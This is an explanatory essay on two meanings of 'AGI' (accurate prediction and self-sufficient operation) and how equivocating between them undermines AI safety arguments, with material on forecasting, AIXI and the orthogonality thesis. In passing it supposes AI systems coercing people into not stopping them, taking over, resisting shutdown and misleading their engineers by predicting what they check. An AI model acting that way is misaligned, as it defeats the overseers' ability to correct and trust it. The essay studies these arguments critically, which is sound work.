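# Two Meanings of "AGI" in Safety Arguments: Accurate Prediction and Self-Sufficient Operation

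## Two definitions of AGI, and how an argument can slip between them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for machine intelligence that works across many kinds of problem, with human ability as the rough standard. Several AI companies have made it their stated goal, some government strategies refer to it, and much of the writing on the dangers of AI concerns what would happen once it exists. Writers disagree about what AGI is, and their definitions cover substantially different machines. A safety claim that holds for the machines under one definition can therefore fail for those under another.

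### Where the term came from

*Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997) contains the earliest known use of "AGI". Mark Gubrud warned a conference on molecular nanotechnology that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could each make a standoff between equal powers unstable. He used "AGI" to mean systems that match or beat the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. These systems had to be able to take over from people at jobs like running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle, but they did not have to copy the brain or be conscious.

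This defines AGI by ability. A little later in the same paper, Gubrud argues that once computers have replaced enough human brains, a country's military production can run itself. He adds that a fully automated production system is by definition potentially self-replicating, though its cycle would be much slower than that of molecular machines. Gubrud used "AGI" only for the replacement brain, and treated the self-running economy as something a country might build with it. Later writers have used the term for both.

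The term spread by another route. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Its provisional title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, later a cofounder of DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he didn't love the phrase but thought the alternatives were worse. "Strong AI" was available, but philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds, and it implied that other researchers were working on weak AI. Goertzel dates the book to 2005, while IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* says the term caught on in 2007. Goertzel says none of the three words quite fits, partly because no real system is totally general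 and, outside some abstract mathematics, nobody has a fully clear idea of what intelligence is.

At that time the term was partly a protest. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls that researchers adopted it because they felt the field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI then, remembers it as a put-down of everyone who worked on such tasks. Earlier ambitions for AI had included physical work. Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon be able to read Shakespeare and grease a car. But handling objects remained hard for machines, and Mitchell describes how definitions of AGI gradually dropped physical tasks, narrowing first to mastery of cognitive tasks and then to whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.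 Meeting that last definition does not imply that a machine can do physical work such as repairing a power line.

Current definitions of AGI vary widely. METR's *AGI*, a short survey by a group that evaluates AI models, lists OpenAI's 2018 charter ("highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work"), a Google DeepMind scale that grades systems against skilled people, and purely economic tests such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world GDP. A popular enough chatbot might pass the profit test without being able to do anything new. People therefore still disagree about whether AGI is already here. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, writing in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, rejected the commentator Dean Ball's claim that the model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, because people could still do useful mental work that it could not,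 such as managing a profitable vending machine. Cotra added that this was not the most interesting dispute, because the term is so vague. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reached the opposite conclusion, using criteria that the consultancy had written in August 2025.

### Prediction and self-sufficiency

Nearly all of these definitions are based on how well a system does human work. Two others, which are not, matter more for arguments about whether people can keep AGI safe.

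A system is AGI under the **predictive definition** if it accurately predicts a wide range of complex systems, whether or not it acts. It is AGI under the **self-sufficiency definition** if it senses and acts across many domains and can run, repair and reproduce itself without humans.

The predictive definition resembles views in psychology and philosophy, where some theorists treat intelligence itself as accurate prediction. The self-sufficiency definition is used mainly by a smaller group of writers on AI risk. Remmelt Ellen's *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* drops "general AI" as too vague and instead uses "fully autonomous" AI, meaning code stored in hardware that keeps learning, and that learns to perpetuate its own existence even with no humans or other organic life around. Ellen made the change because it sets a minimum for how general the system must be, namely general enough to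 keep itself going.

| | Predictive definition | Self-sufficiency definition |
|---|---|---|
| What one measures | Accuracy, over many kinds of complex system | Whether the machinery lasts and multiplies with no people |
| Does it need goals? | No | No explicit ones, though its parts must in effect maintain the whole |
| Must it act? | No; a number on a screen is enough | Yes, and physically |
| What kind of thing is it? | A model | A whole industrial system, from mines and power stations to chips and robots |

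As the row about goals indicates, machinery can maintain itself without wanting to survive. A forest, for example, maintains and reproduces itself without having plans. Ellen makes this point in the comments under an earlier post, *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?* (2023), where a critic describes the physical needs of machines as a "motive" for them to despoil the Earth. Ellen rejects the word. Small dinosaurs had no motive to grow feathers, but selection produced feathers anyway. An argument that starts from what AGI will want therefore needs a further premise about goals, whichever definition its author uses.

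The last row also has odd consequences. An engineer can copy a model onto a disk or delete it, but can't do either with an industrial system. Whether such a system exists also depends partly on what people have chosen to install. Cotra, whose "self-sufficient AI population" closely resembles Ellen's machinery, points out that a model might be capable of running every power station and chip factory while people still ran them themselves. The same model could then be part of an AGI in one world and not in another.

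Even writers within one line of research word their definitions differently. Ellen, in *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, reproduces a contrast between narrow and general AI from the systems theorist Forrest Landry. In it, general AI senses and acts in several domains, can modify itself, and runs on a top-level procedure that could be effectively anything, so nobody can determine whether its builders fixed all of its aims. This definition doesn't require the AI to supply its own electricity or spare parts, so a program on a rented server might satisfy it.

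### Neither definition implies the other

Suppose a company builds a nearly perfect forecasting system. It gives accurate odds on tomorrow's rain, next year's epidemics, bond prices and how a new drug will behave in the liver. It runs in a data centre where technicians replace failed drives and a utility supplies the power. The system is clearly AGI under the predictive definition, but it doesn't meet the self-sufficiency definition at all, because without people it would stop once its backup generators ran out of fuel.

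Predicting the results of an action is different from taking it. Even if a very accurate forecaster could work out how to build robots and power plants, that would not mean it could build them. It could predict to the minute when its own power will fail and still be unable to prevent the failure.

The opposite case is an automated economy of mediocre machines. Its mines, smelters, solar farms and chip plants run under simple controllers, each adequate at its own job and useless at any other. The economy relies on redundancy instead of foresight, so if one plant floods, three others keep running. Repair robots replace worn parts and each other. No component or combination of components could forecast an election or the course of a disease. But the economy needs no people, so it meets the self-sufficiency definition and fails the predictive one. Grass and bacteria suggest that this combination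 is not absurd, since they have sustained themselves for a very long time with very little forecasting.

The automated economy in the second case does make some predictions, since any controller predicts something, such as how hot the furnace will be in a minute, but its predictions lack breadth and accuracy. Such an economy may also be hard to build. Cotra expects that machines surviving without people would have to find new materials and sources of power as the old ones ran out and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, and would eventually do science well beyond the human frontier. If so, self-sufficient machinery that lasted would probably be a very good predictor as well. That seems reasonable, but it is a claim about engineering and ecology and does not follow from the definitions. Anyone who argues from self-sufficiency to prediction, or from prediction to self-sufficiency,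 has to state and defend the connection.

### The several meanings of "autonomous"

Much of the confusion comes from the word "autonomous". OpenAI's charter calls AGI "highly autonomous", and Ellen calls self-sufficient machinery "fully autonomous", but the two phrases differ in more than degree. METR's working definition, for example, covers AI that can do nearly all desk work as well as an expert, including difficult projects that last for months. Such a system would have a great deal of *task autonomy*, meaning that it carries out long tasks without step-by-step human direction, but people would still supply its power and hardware and do the repairs. METR's definition explicitly excludes physical work, so meeting it, however well, would not make a system self-sufficient.

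Task autonomy and self-sufficiency differ in what people must keep doing for the system to run. A system with task autonomy carries on without further instructions until its project is finished, but it stops if people no longer deliver electricity and spare parts. Self-sufficient machinery would keep running without the instructions or the deliveries.

"Fully autonomous" has at least one other sense. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses it for AI that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. An agent could do that on a rented server, and self-maintaining machinery could in principle run for centuries with exactly the objectives its builders gave it. Ellen's posts and the paper both warn against "fully autonomous" AI, but they are largely warning about different things.

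A system with task autonomy can still be dangerous even if it depends on people. They could use that dependence to stop it, but they may fail to do so, or the system may persuade or coerce them into leaving it alone. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could in effect take over the world while still relying on humans for key physical work. The distinction still matters because cutting the power is a possible, if poor, defense against a system with task autonomy, but hardly a defense against machinery that builds and guards its own power stations.

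### How the slip happens

Equivocation is the use of one word in two senses within an argument, so that the conclusion only seems to follow. Here is a short example:

1. AGI is coming soon.
2. People cannot correct AGI.
3. Therefore something that people cannot correct is coming soon.

On the page this is valid. Suppose, though, that the evidence for line 1 is a run of improving forecasts and test scores, so that "AGI" there means an accurate predictor, while the case for line 2 rests on how self-maintaining machinery would behave over centuries. Write *P* for "predicts a wide range of complex systems accurately", *S* for "is self-sufficient", *N* for "arrives soon" and *U* for "people cannot correct it". The argument is then:

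- There is an *x* such that *Px* and *Nx*.
- For every *x*, if *Sx* then *Ux*.
- Therefore there is an *x* such that *Nx* and *Ux*.

Nothing connects *P* to *S*, so the inference is invalid, as one counterexample shows. In this counterexample, the world's only AI system is the forecaster from the data centre, which is due next spring and which its engineers can retrain or switch off whenever they like. Both premises are true there, the second trivially because that world has no self-sufficient machinery, but the conclusion is false.

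The slip is easy to miss because each premise may be reasonable in its original context. A writer takes a timeline from one author and an argument about uncontrollability from another, and the shared term "AGI" hides the difference in meaning. The same mistake can also lead to a reassuring conclusion. Someone thinking of a predictor might argue that AGI only answers questions, that companies are building AGI, and that what they are building therefore only answers questions. If the companies are in fact building agents and automated factories, this argument proves as little as the alarming one.

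### The substitution test

The philosopher David Chalmers described a general remedy in "Verbal Disputes" (2011). The standard example of a verbal dispute is William James's story about a squirrel clinging to a tree trunk. A man walks round the tree, and the squirrel keeps shifting so that the trunk is always between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "go round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then at its side, behind it and at its other side. Distinguishing these two meanings resolves the dispute.

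Chalmers proposes banning the contested word and checking whether the two sides can still state a disagreement that was part of their original dispute. The dispute has substance if they can, and otherwise it was about the word. In a variant, each side keeps the word but marks its own meaning with a subscript. Chalmers allows that a few very basic concepts may be impossible to restate in simpler terms, but AGI is surely not one of them.

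We can test a single argument the same way, by replacing the disputed word with the same definition in every premise and then checking whether the premises are still true and the conclusion still follows. With the predictive definition, the example becomes: a system that accurately predicts a wide range of complex systems is coming soon; people cannot correct any such system; so something they cannot correct is coming soon. The conclusion now follows, but the second premise is unsupported, because engineers routinely retrain predictive models and switch them off, and greater accuracy does not by itself stop them from doing so.

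The argument is also valid under the self-sufficiency definition, but now the first premise is the problem. It is about machinery that mines its own ore and builds its own chips, and a high score on a reasoning test is rather weak evidence that such machinery is coming soon. Someone might still believe it. In January 2026, Cotra gave better-than-even odds to a self-sufficient AI population within ten years. But that forecast is as much about robots and supply chains as about models, and a reader who accepted "AGI is coming soon" because of test scores has not yet accepted it.

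An argument that fails the test can often be repaired by adding the missing step. Here, that step would be something like "soon after accurate predictors exist, people will use them to build self-sufficient machinery". Gubrud's 1997 paper contains a version of it, with military competition as the driving force. With that step included, the argument is valid, and critics can focus on how quickly firms and armies could automate physical production and whether they would want to.

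The comments under Ellen's 2023 post contain a small example of the method in use. The critic had summed up Ellen's position as the claim that, however friendly the first AIs are, evolutionary pressure will lead some of their descendants to destroy the biosphere. Ellen asked the critic to replace "the first AIs" with "the first self-sufficient learning machinery". The critic had earlier objected that AI is growing up dependent on humans and constrained by them, which might shape it much as natural selection shaped children. That description fits the first AIs but, by definition, not the first self-sufficient machinery. Part of the objection still holds, because designers might build in a lasting restraint *before* the machinery becomes self-sufficient. Ellen agrees that this is the question, so their remaining disagreement is about engineering.

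The same exchange also contains a mistaken charge of equivocation. The critic observed that human societies have resisted dangerous incentives for generations, and suggested that AI might do the same. Ellen called it an equivocation to swap "humans" for "AGI". The critic's argument is an analogy, possibly a weak one, and every word in it keeps its meaning. Substituting definitions will not show whether the analogy is weak, because that depends on whether humans and self-sufficient machines are alike in the respects that matter.

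### Explication, and the precedent of "probability"

A test that works by inserting definitions does not show which definition to prefer. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced a similar confusion in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), and he doubted that such questions have right answers. He called the task *explication*, which means replacing a loose everyday concept with an exact one fit for scientific use. A good replacement is exact, fruitful, simple, and similar enough to the old concept to serve in most of the same places. It can be less similar if it does better on the other criteria. For example, people once counted whales as fish, but zoologists adopted a concept of fish that excluded them. The new concept was less similar to the everyday one but much more useful to zoology. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) applies Carnap's approach to AI.

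When scholars of Carnap's day attacked one another's definitions of probability, many of them were defending good accounts of different things. Carnap examined what each was trying to define and found two concepts. One was the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis, as when a historian says that a letter is probably a forgery. The other was relative frequency in the long run, as when a casino works out how often a wheel will stop on red. He named them probability₁ and probability₂, and held that no broader concept covers both.

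Chen sees the same risk for intelligence. If "more intelligent" means one thing when people compare two AI agents and another when they compare two humans, the term covers two concepts. This can work well, as it has for computer scientists, who use "complexity" for both the time or memory an algorithm uses and the number of layers in a neural network. But it causes misunderstanding, especially when the aim is to compare humans with machines, and Chen goes on to look for a single definition, based on prediction, that would work for both.

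AGI seems better treated like probability, as a term with two meanings, than as a term in need of a single definition. It is hard to think of a useful concept that covers both the forecaster on its server and the automated economy of mediocre machines but excludes most other technology. Carnap's criteria also don't settle which definition is better. The self-sufficiency definition is more exact in one respect, because its test is easy to state (whether the machines would still be running fifty years after people were removed), while the predictive definition requires a list of systems and a standard of accuracy. The predictive definition is simpler. Both do rather badly on similarity, because most people who say "AGI" mean something that can do a person's job. Which is more fruitful depends on the question. The predictive definition is more useful for deciding how far to trust a machine's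 advice about a new drug, since it hardly matters there who repairs the servers, and the self-sufficiency definition is more useful for asking whether machines could outlast us.

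## Intelligence defined as accurate prediction

The predictive definition of AGI resembles earlier definitions of intelligence in animals and people. In 2007 Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter reviewed about 70 definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In 2022 Trond Tjøstheim and Andreas Stephens of Lund University objected that this definition leaves out how animals achieve their goals, which they said animals do by predicting.

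They argue that intelligence is, at least approximately, accurate prediction. They also argue that general intelligence is roughly the ability to separate a pattern from its context and use it to make accurate predictions in new contexts, together with the ability to transform and compare things in the mind.

### Why animals predict

The argument for the first thesis starts from the fact that an animal needs time to sense, choose and move. If its surroundings change faster than that, reacting is always too late. An anti-aircraft gunner has to aim where the aircraft will be when the shell arrives, and a lion chasing an antelope has the same problem. Natural selection favours animals that predict well, because they save energy and get more food, and it also favours prey that are hard to predict.

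Tjøstheim and Stephens divide accuracy into two parts. *Trueness* is how close the predictions are, on average, to the right value, and *precision* is how tightly they cluster. A lion that expects prey at a waterhole makes a true prediction if prey turns up, and a precise one if it expects antelope, rather than zebra, in the morning.

An animal can predict very well without being general. *Portia*, a jumping spider, hunts other spiders by plucking their webs and adjusting the rhythm until they respond as it wants. It can also plan a detour to prey it can no longer see. Yet it seems to learn very little, and Tjøstheim and Stephens count it as highly intelligent for a spider but narrow. They think varied surroundings select for generality more than difficult prey does. One study found that city finches were better than country finches at solving problems and unlearning old rules.

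Generality depends on working memory. An animal with enough of it can hold a pattern learned in one place, suppress the details that no longer matter, imagine changes and compare each result with the one it wants. This allows trial and error without moving. The resulting predictions are less precise, because some of the discarded context was useful, so a general prediction is worthwhile if it beats guessing by enough to justify the brain tissue it requires.

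The comparison "with the one it wants" presupposes a goal. Animals are hungry or frightened while they predict, so the evidence from biology always involves goals and can't show whether prediction without them would be enough. Tjøstheim and Stephens call their theses approximations and list self-control, motivation and creativity among the things their theses don't cover. They also accept that an animal might foresee events but lack the skill to change them.

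### When "prediction" means a goal

Three years later, Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025), in *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*, shifted the emphasis from prediction to control. They describe intelligent behaviour as adaptive control, in which accurate predictions let an organism sustain itself in changing surroundings with limited information and energy. An abstract prediction is useful only once it fits a particular place and moment, so they add a step called *re-concretisation*, in which the animal fills in the details from its current situation. For example, a crow that has learned to fish out hidden food with a tool can apply the idea to grubs in a tree or scraps in a bin.

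Poth and colleagues use a temperature controller as one illustration. A circuit compares a sensor reading with the desired temperature, and a heater works to remove the difference. They say that the desired temperature can count as a prediction and the difference as a prediction error. They are following *predictive processing*, a theory that the brain constantly reduces the gap between what it expects to sense and what it does sense, either by revising the expectation or by changing the world to match it.

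"Prediction" is also ambiguous. The predictive definition of AGI uses it in the ordinary sense of forecasting, where a system reduces error by revising its forecasts, as a weather forecaster does. A system can also reduce error by changing the world to match its prediction. If a thermostat's setting of 20 degrees is treated as a forecast for a room at 15, the forecast is wrong, and the thermostat corrects the error by heating the room rather than changing the setting. A system that minimises error by acting has something very like a goal, so anyone who concludes that a system merely forecasts because it minimises prediction error is equivocating.

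In the revision, Poth and colleagues consider an artificial system well adapted if it is likely to persist and replicate, or to propagate information, in the conditions it faces. This is close to the self-sufficiency definition.

They also doubted in 2025 that language models could fit predictions to concrete situations, since the models respond to an input and then do nothing further. That objection is now dated, because forecasting agents look up the news and revise their estimates. Their point about energy holds up better, since a bad prediction uses up an animal's own reserves, while a language model's owner pays for its electricity.

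Chen reaches a similar view through a different objection to defining intelligence as prediction. Under that definition, two people who foresee rain are equally intelligent even if only one takes an umbrella, and a weather forecasting system also counts as intelligent. Chen finds both results unacceptable and proposes the *extended predictive hypothesis*, which defines intelligence as the ability to predict accurately and to benefit from the predictions. The second part, which Chen calls *gainability*, consists of thinking up feasible actions and evaluating the states they lead to. The benefit may go to someone else, as when a parent works for the family's sake.

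Chen says that Tjøstheim and Stephens left benefit out largely because observers disagree about it. An animal that licks its wound is acting intelligently if licking helps the wound heal, and unintelligently if it causes infection. Chen replies that the everyday concept of intelligence was always partly subjective.

The umbrella case is less decisive than it looks, because whether the person without one was foolish depends on whether they minded getting wet. Chen's definition includes such preferences, so the safety claim that an intelligent system values some outcomes over others becomes true by definition. But the forecaster in its data centre, however accurate, no longer counts as intelligent until someone gives it something to value.

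### Grading a forecast

Trueness and precision don't yet amount to a measure of accuracy, because they leave open how much of one is worth how much of the other. Scoring rules settle this. Under the *logarithmic score*, a forecaster receives the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever then happened. The score is zero for complete confidence in the right outcome and negative otherwise. If an event has probability p and the forecaster reports q, the average score is

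p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The slope of this expression as q varies is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q). It is zero only where q equals p, and the curve bends downwards, so the forecaster does best by reporting the true probability. That makes it a proper scoring rule, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. The Brier score, which is the squared distance between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), is proper as well. Here are the averages for an event with probability 0.8:

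| Reported probability | Logarithmic score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Stated probability used as the score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | −0.50 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | −0.54 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 0.99 | −0.93 | 0.20 | 0.79 |

The last column shows a tempting but bad rule, which scores forecasters by the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Under that rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting certainty, even when they are unsure. A model trained on it would become confident rather than accurate.

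The logarithmic score also penalizes false precision more heavily than excessive vagueness. Suppose a forecaster gives tomorrow's temperature as a bell curve with the correct centre. Narrowing the curve improves the average score only until its width matches the real spread of outcomes. Compared with a curve of the correct width, one half as wide scores 0.81 lower on average, and one twice as wide scores 0.32 lower.

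Scores are hard to compare across different sets of questions. A perfect forecaster of fair coin tosses has an average log score of −0.69, while an unskilled forecaster of sunrises scores close to zero. The list of systems that the predictive definition needs must therefore also include a weight for each system.

### The ideal predictor, with and without a goal

Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, proposed in the 1960s a way to weigh hypotheses without choosing a list by hand. Take a string of bits x, and consider every computable hypothesis about what produces it. Give each hypothesis a weight that halves with every extra bit in the shortest program that expresses it:

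M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x), summed over all computable hypotheses ν

Here K(ν) is the length of that shortest program, and ν(x) is the probability that hypothesis ν assigns to the string x. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. Hypotheses that assign low probability to the observed data lose influence as more data come in. After a few dozen alternating zeros and ones, the very short program that alternates them endlessly dominates the sum.

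The proof of convergence is short. Suppose a computable process μ generates the bits. Since μ is one of the hypotheses in the sum, M(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) times μ(x) for every string x. Taking logarithms shows that the predictor's total logarithmic score never falls more than K(μ) ln 2 below that of someone who knew μ from the start. If μ takes 1,000 bits to write down, the shortfall is at most 693 over an endless string. The squared errors in the predictor's probabilities then sum to at most half that on average, about 347. Errors of 0.1 or more therefore occur on at most about 35,000 steps on average, out of infinitely many.

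No machine can carry this out exactly, because no program can compute K for every hypothesis. It is still useful as a definition of ideal prediction, and it contains no goals.

Hutter's AIXI is an ideal agent built around the same kind of predictor. At each step it chooses an action a, then receives an observation o and a number r, its reward. If h is the history so far, the value of its position is

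V(h) = max over a of Σ M(o, r | h, a) × [r + V(h, a, o, r)]

with the sum running over all possible observations and rewards, and the calculation continuing to some fixed horizon. For each action, AIXI works out what would probably follow, adds up the reward it can expect if it goes on choosing well, and takes the action with the highest total. M does all the forecasting. The goal lies entirely in r, and the instruction to choose lies in "max". Without those two, what remains is a predictor that gives the likely result of every action and takes none. If an engineer reverses the sign of r where it is added up, the agent avoids everything it used to seek, with no change to its predictor. Chen's gainability has the same two parts, a range of actions and a value for each result.

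Legg and Hutter then turned this into a measure of *universal intelligence*:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

V(π, μ) is the total reward that an agent with policy π can expect in environment μ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The measure applies Solomonoff's weights to these expected rewards, so simple environments count most. Because the measure is based on reward, an agent that only makes forecasts does well only in environments that reward forecasts.

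Solomonoff's guarantee does not carry over to the agent. Bennett (2025), in *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, stresses that a program's length depends on the machine that runs it, and that the right choice of machine can make any software agent optimal by Legg and Hutter's measure. For a predictor that only observes, changing the machine changes K by a fixed amount, which a long enough string outweighs. But an agent's actions partly determine what it observes. If its initial weights strongly favour a world in which any unfamiliar action brings lasting misery, it will never try one and so never learn that it was wrong.

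Bennett concludes more broadly that software has no intelligence by itself, since success also depends on the hardware and the surroundings, including the people who judge the result. That seems right for success at tasks, but the argument is weaker for forecasts of events that the forecaster cannot influence, because anyone can check the stated probability later.

### Limits on prediction

Even the ideal predictor only approaches the probabilities of the true process, and these don't help predict the toss of a fair coin. Real predictors are limited further because, given any program that predicts bits, a programmer can write a second program that runs the first and outputs whichever bit the first rated less likely. The first program is then wrong at every step, even though the sequence is computable. Solomonoff's predictor avoids this problem only because it is not computable. The antelope's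 zigzag is a rough natural version of the same strategy. Since no actual machine can predict everything, a sensible predictive definition has to require accuracy close to what is attainable.

In chaotic systems such as the atmosphere, small errors grow roughly exponentially. If an initial error e doubles every T days and the forecast stops being useful when the error reaches size E, the forecast is useful for T × log₂(E/e) days. Measuring the initial state a thousand times more accurately therefore adds about ten doubling times, or twenty days if the error doubles every two days. Another thousandfold improvement adds only twenty more. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that smaller disturbances grow faster in flows like the atmosphere, so each further improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human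 forecasters* says weather forecasts become random at about 15 days.

Chaos limits how well even a superhuman AI could foresee, years in advance, exactly how a crowd or a market will move. It limits what an AI could bring about much less. A sailor who cannot foresee a single gust can still reach the harbour by correcting course after each one, and a thermostat can hold a room at 20 degrees without a weather forecast. Someone who argues that the world is too chaotic to predict, and therefore too chaotic for AGI to control, has switched from the predictive definition to a claim about agents.

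### Machine forecasting in 2026

Computers have long made forecasts in narrow fields such as the weather. Language models are a better test of whether computers can forecast across many fields, and they have improved very quickly. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that in 2023 GPT-4 could not significantly beat a forecaster who answered 50% to every question. On ForecastBench, an ongoing forecasting test, the early models' best Brier score was 0.122. This was about the same as the general public's 0.121 and much worse than the 0.096 of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The models reached that score only when they were shown the crowd's forecasts on some of the questions.

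In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. According to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the leading system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms, which tend to involve one-off events. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters had last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the test compared improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. The objection is fair, and the Institute had listed the same problem among its caveats.

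Live contests avoid this problem. The forecasting platform Metaculus pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bots' score relative to the professionals, where zero would be a tie. The score was −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), but four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot. In September, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament with hundreds of entrants, though the Hindustan Times notes that the entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

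On questions of this kind, the best machines and the best people forecast about equally well. The questions covered restrictions on data centres, the spread of a hantavirus outbreak and the price of oil. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes an agent that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. This looks much like re-concretisation, and it fits poorly with Chen's view that current AI mostly makes quick, *reactive* predictions, triggered by an input and never updated.

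The questions all ask whether something will happen or how large some figure will be, usually within a few months. Under Tjøstheim and Stephens's second thesis, the test of generality is how well accuracy holds up when the context changes, and there is little evidence on this. Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published on Astral Codex Ten, discusses several such changes. One is the move to conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions, and the experts Alexander spoke to thought AI systems were still behind superforecasters.

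Causal questions are harder still. A party may win *because* the economy is already bad, in which case its victory predicts a bad economy without causing one. No one can rerun an election to check, so the institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a strategy game they can restart from a saved position with one thing changed. Forecasts over decades remain almost untested because competent AI forecasters are too new.

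Both human and machine forecasters have predicted AI progress poorly. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous open problems in mathematics, within the year, and AI then solved one. The logarithmic score for that forecast is −3.0, compared with −0.69 for a forecast of 50%. One miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, but Astral Codex Ten points out that the errors have gone in the same direction every year.

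The weakness on conditional and causal questions matters more for safety than the 0.26-point gap. An agent choosing what to do needs to know what would follow from each possible action, which M(o, r | h, a) predicts in Hutter's formula. A machine could match the best human forecasters on next month's news and still predict the effects of its own actions poorly.

Today's AI may already count as AGI under the predictive definition, depending on which systems it must predict and how accurately. A company could also meet the definition by bundling specialized models, such as one for storms, one for oil prices and one for liver enzymes. Tjøstheim and Stephens would not call the bundle general, because nothing learned by one model would carry over to the others.

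### Which safety claims follow from prediction alone

Some warnings about AGI still hold when "AGI" means an accurate predictor, without any assumption about the system's goals. A machine that accurately predicts how chemical compounds act in the body can predict which of them are lethal, so anyone who can question it freely can learn that too. The danger depends on some people asking and acting on the answer. People could also trust the system too much. If it has been tested only on forecasts about the next four months, a government that used it to choose a thirty-year policy would be relying on long-range accuracy that nobody had measured.

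Warnings that AGI will resist being switched off, gather resources or deceive its makers, by contrast, do not follow from accurate prediction alone. A system can correctly put the chance of its own shutdown at 90% without preferring either outcome. An argument that it will resist also needs the premises that it values some outcomes over others and that its outputs can bring those outcomes about. Some writers hold that good prediction itself requires steering, which would supply part of what is missing, but they have to argue for that claim.

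The missing premise is often easy to make true. The forecasting company FutureSearch bets on a prediction market wherever its AI thinks the market price is wrong, and the Hindustan Times reported in September 2026 that its $100,000 portfolio had grown by 6% since June. In this case, r is profit and the actions are bets. The forecasts might be identical to those the company sells as advice.

The reassuring argument that AGI only answers questions fails for the same reason. AIXI contains an ideal predictor, yet all it does is pursue its reward. The argument therefore needs the further premise that nobody has connected the predictor to a goal and a means of acting. If someone has, accuracy increases the danger, because an agent that wanted to mislead its engineers would do it better if it could predict what they would check.

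## The orthogonality thesis and the charge that "intelligence" changes meaning

In Hutter's AIXI, an engineer can replace the reward without touching the predictor. The *orthogonality thesis* extends that separation to intelligence in general. According to the thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in 2012, and it is now a premise in the standard argument that AI poses an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or permanent ruin:

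1. People will probably build machines that far exceed human intelligence.
2. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.
3. Power helps to achieve most final goals, so a sufficiently intelligent agent will usually seek it.
4. Therefore a machine that far exceeds human intelligence may seek power at humanity's expense, with disastrous results.

As the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow observes in *Instrumental Divergence*, Bostrom never set the argument out step by step, so any numbered version is someone else's reconstruction. Every line of this one contains "intelligence" or "intelligent", and the argument works only if the word has the same meaning throughout.

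### Bostrom's definition and his two theses

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". An agent with this skill can predict the results of its possible actions, combine actions into plans, and pick the plan that best serves its goal. This definition is more demanding than the predictive definition of AGI because it also requires planning and means-ends reasoning.

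The definition does not require sensible goals. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. When planning ahead, the man would rather have agony on a Tuesday than a slight ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man could still be brilliant at planning around this preference.

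Defined this way, intelligence leaves goals almost entirely open, since a method for finding good plans works whatever the plans are for. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about which combinations are possible. It gives no odds, and it doesn't imply that engineers could easily install the goal they want. (Bostrom does think that a machine that cares only about counting grains of sand would be easier to build than one with human values.)

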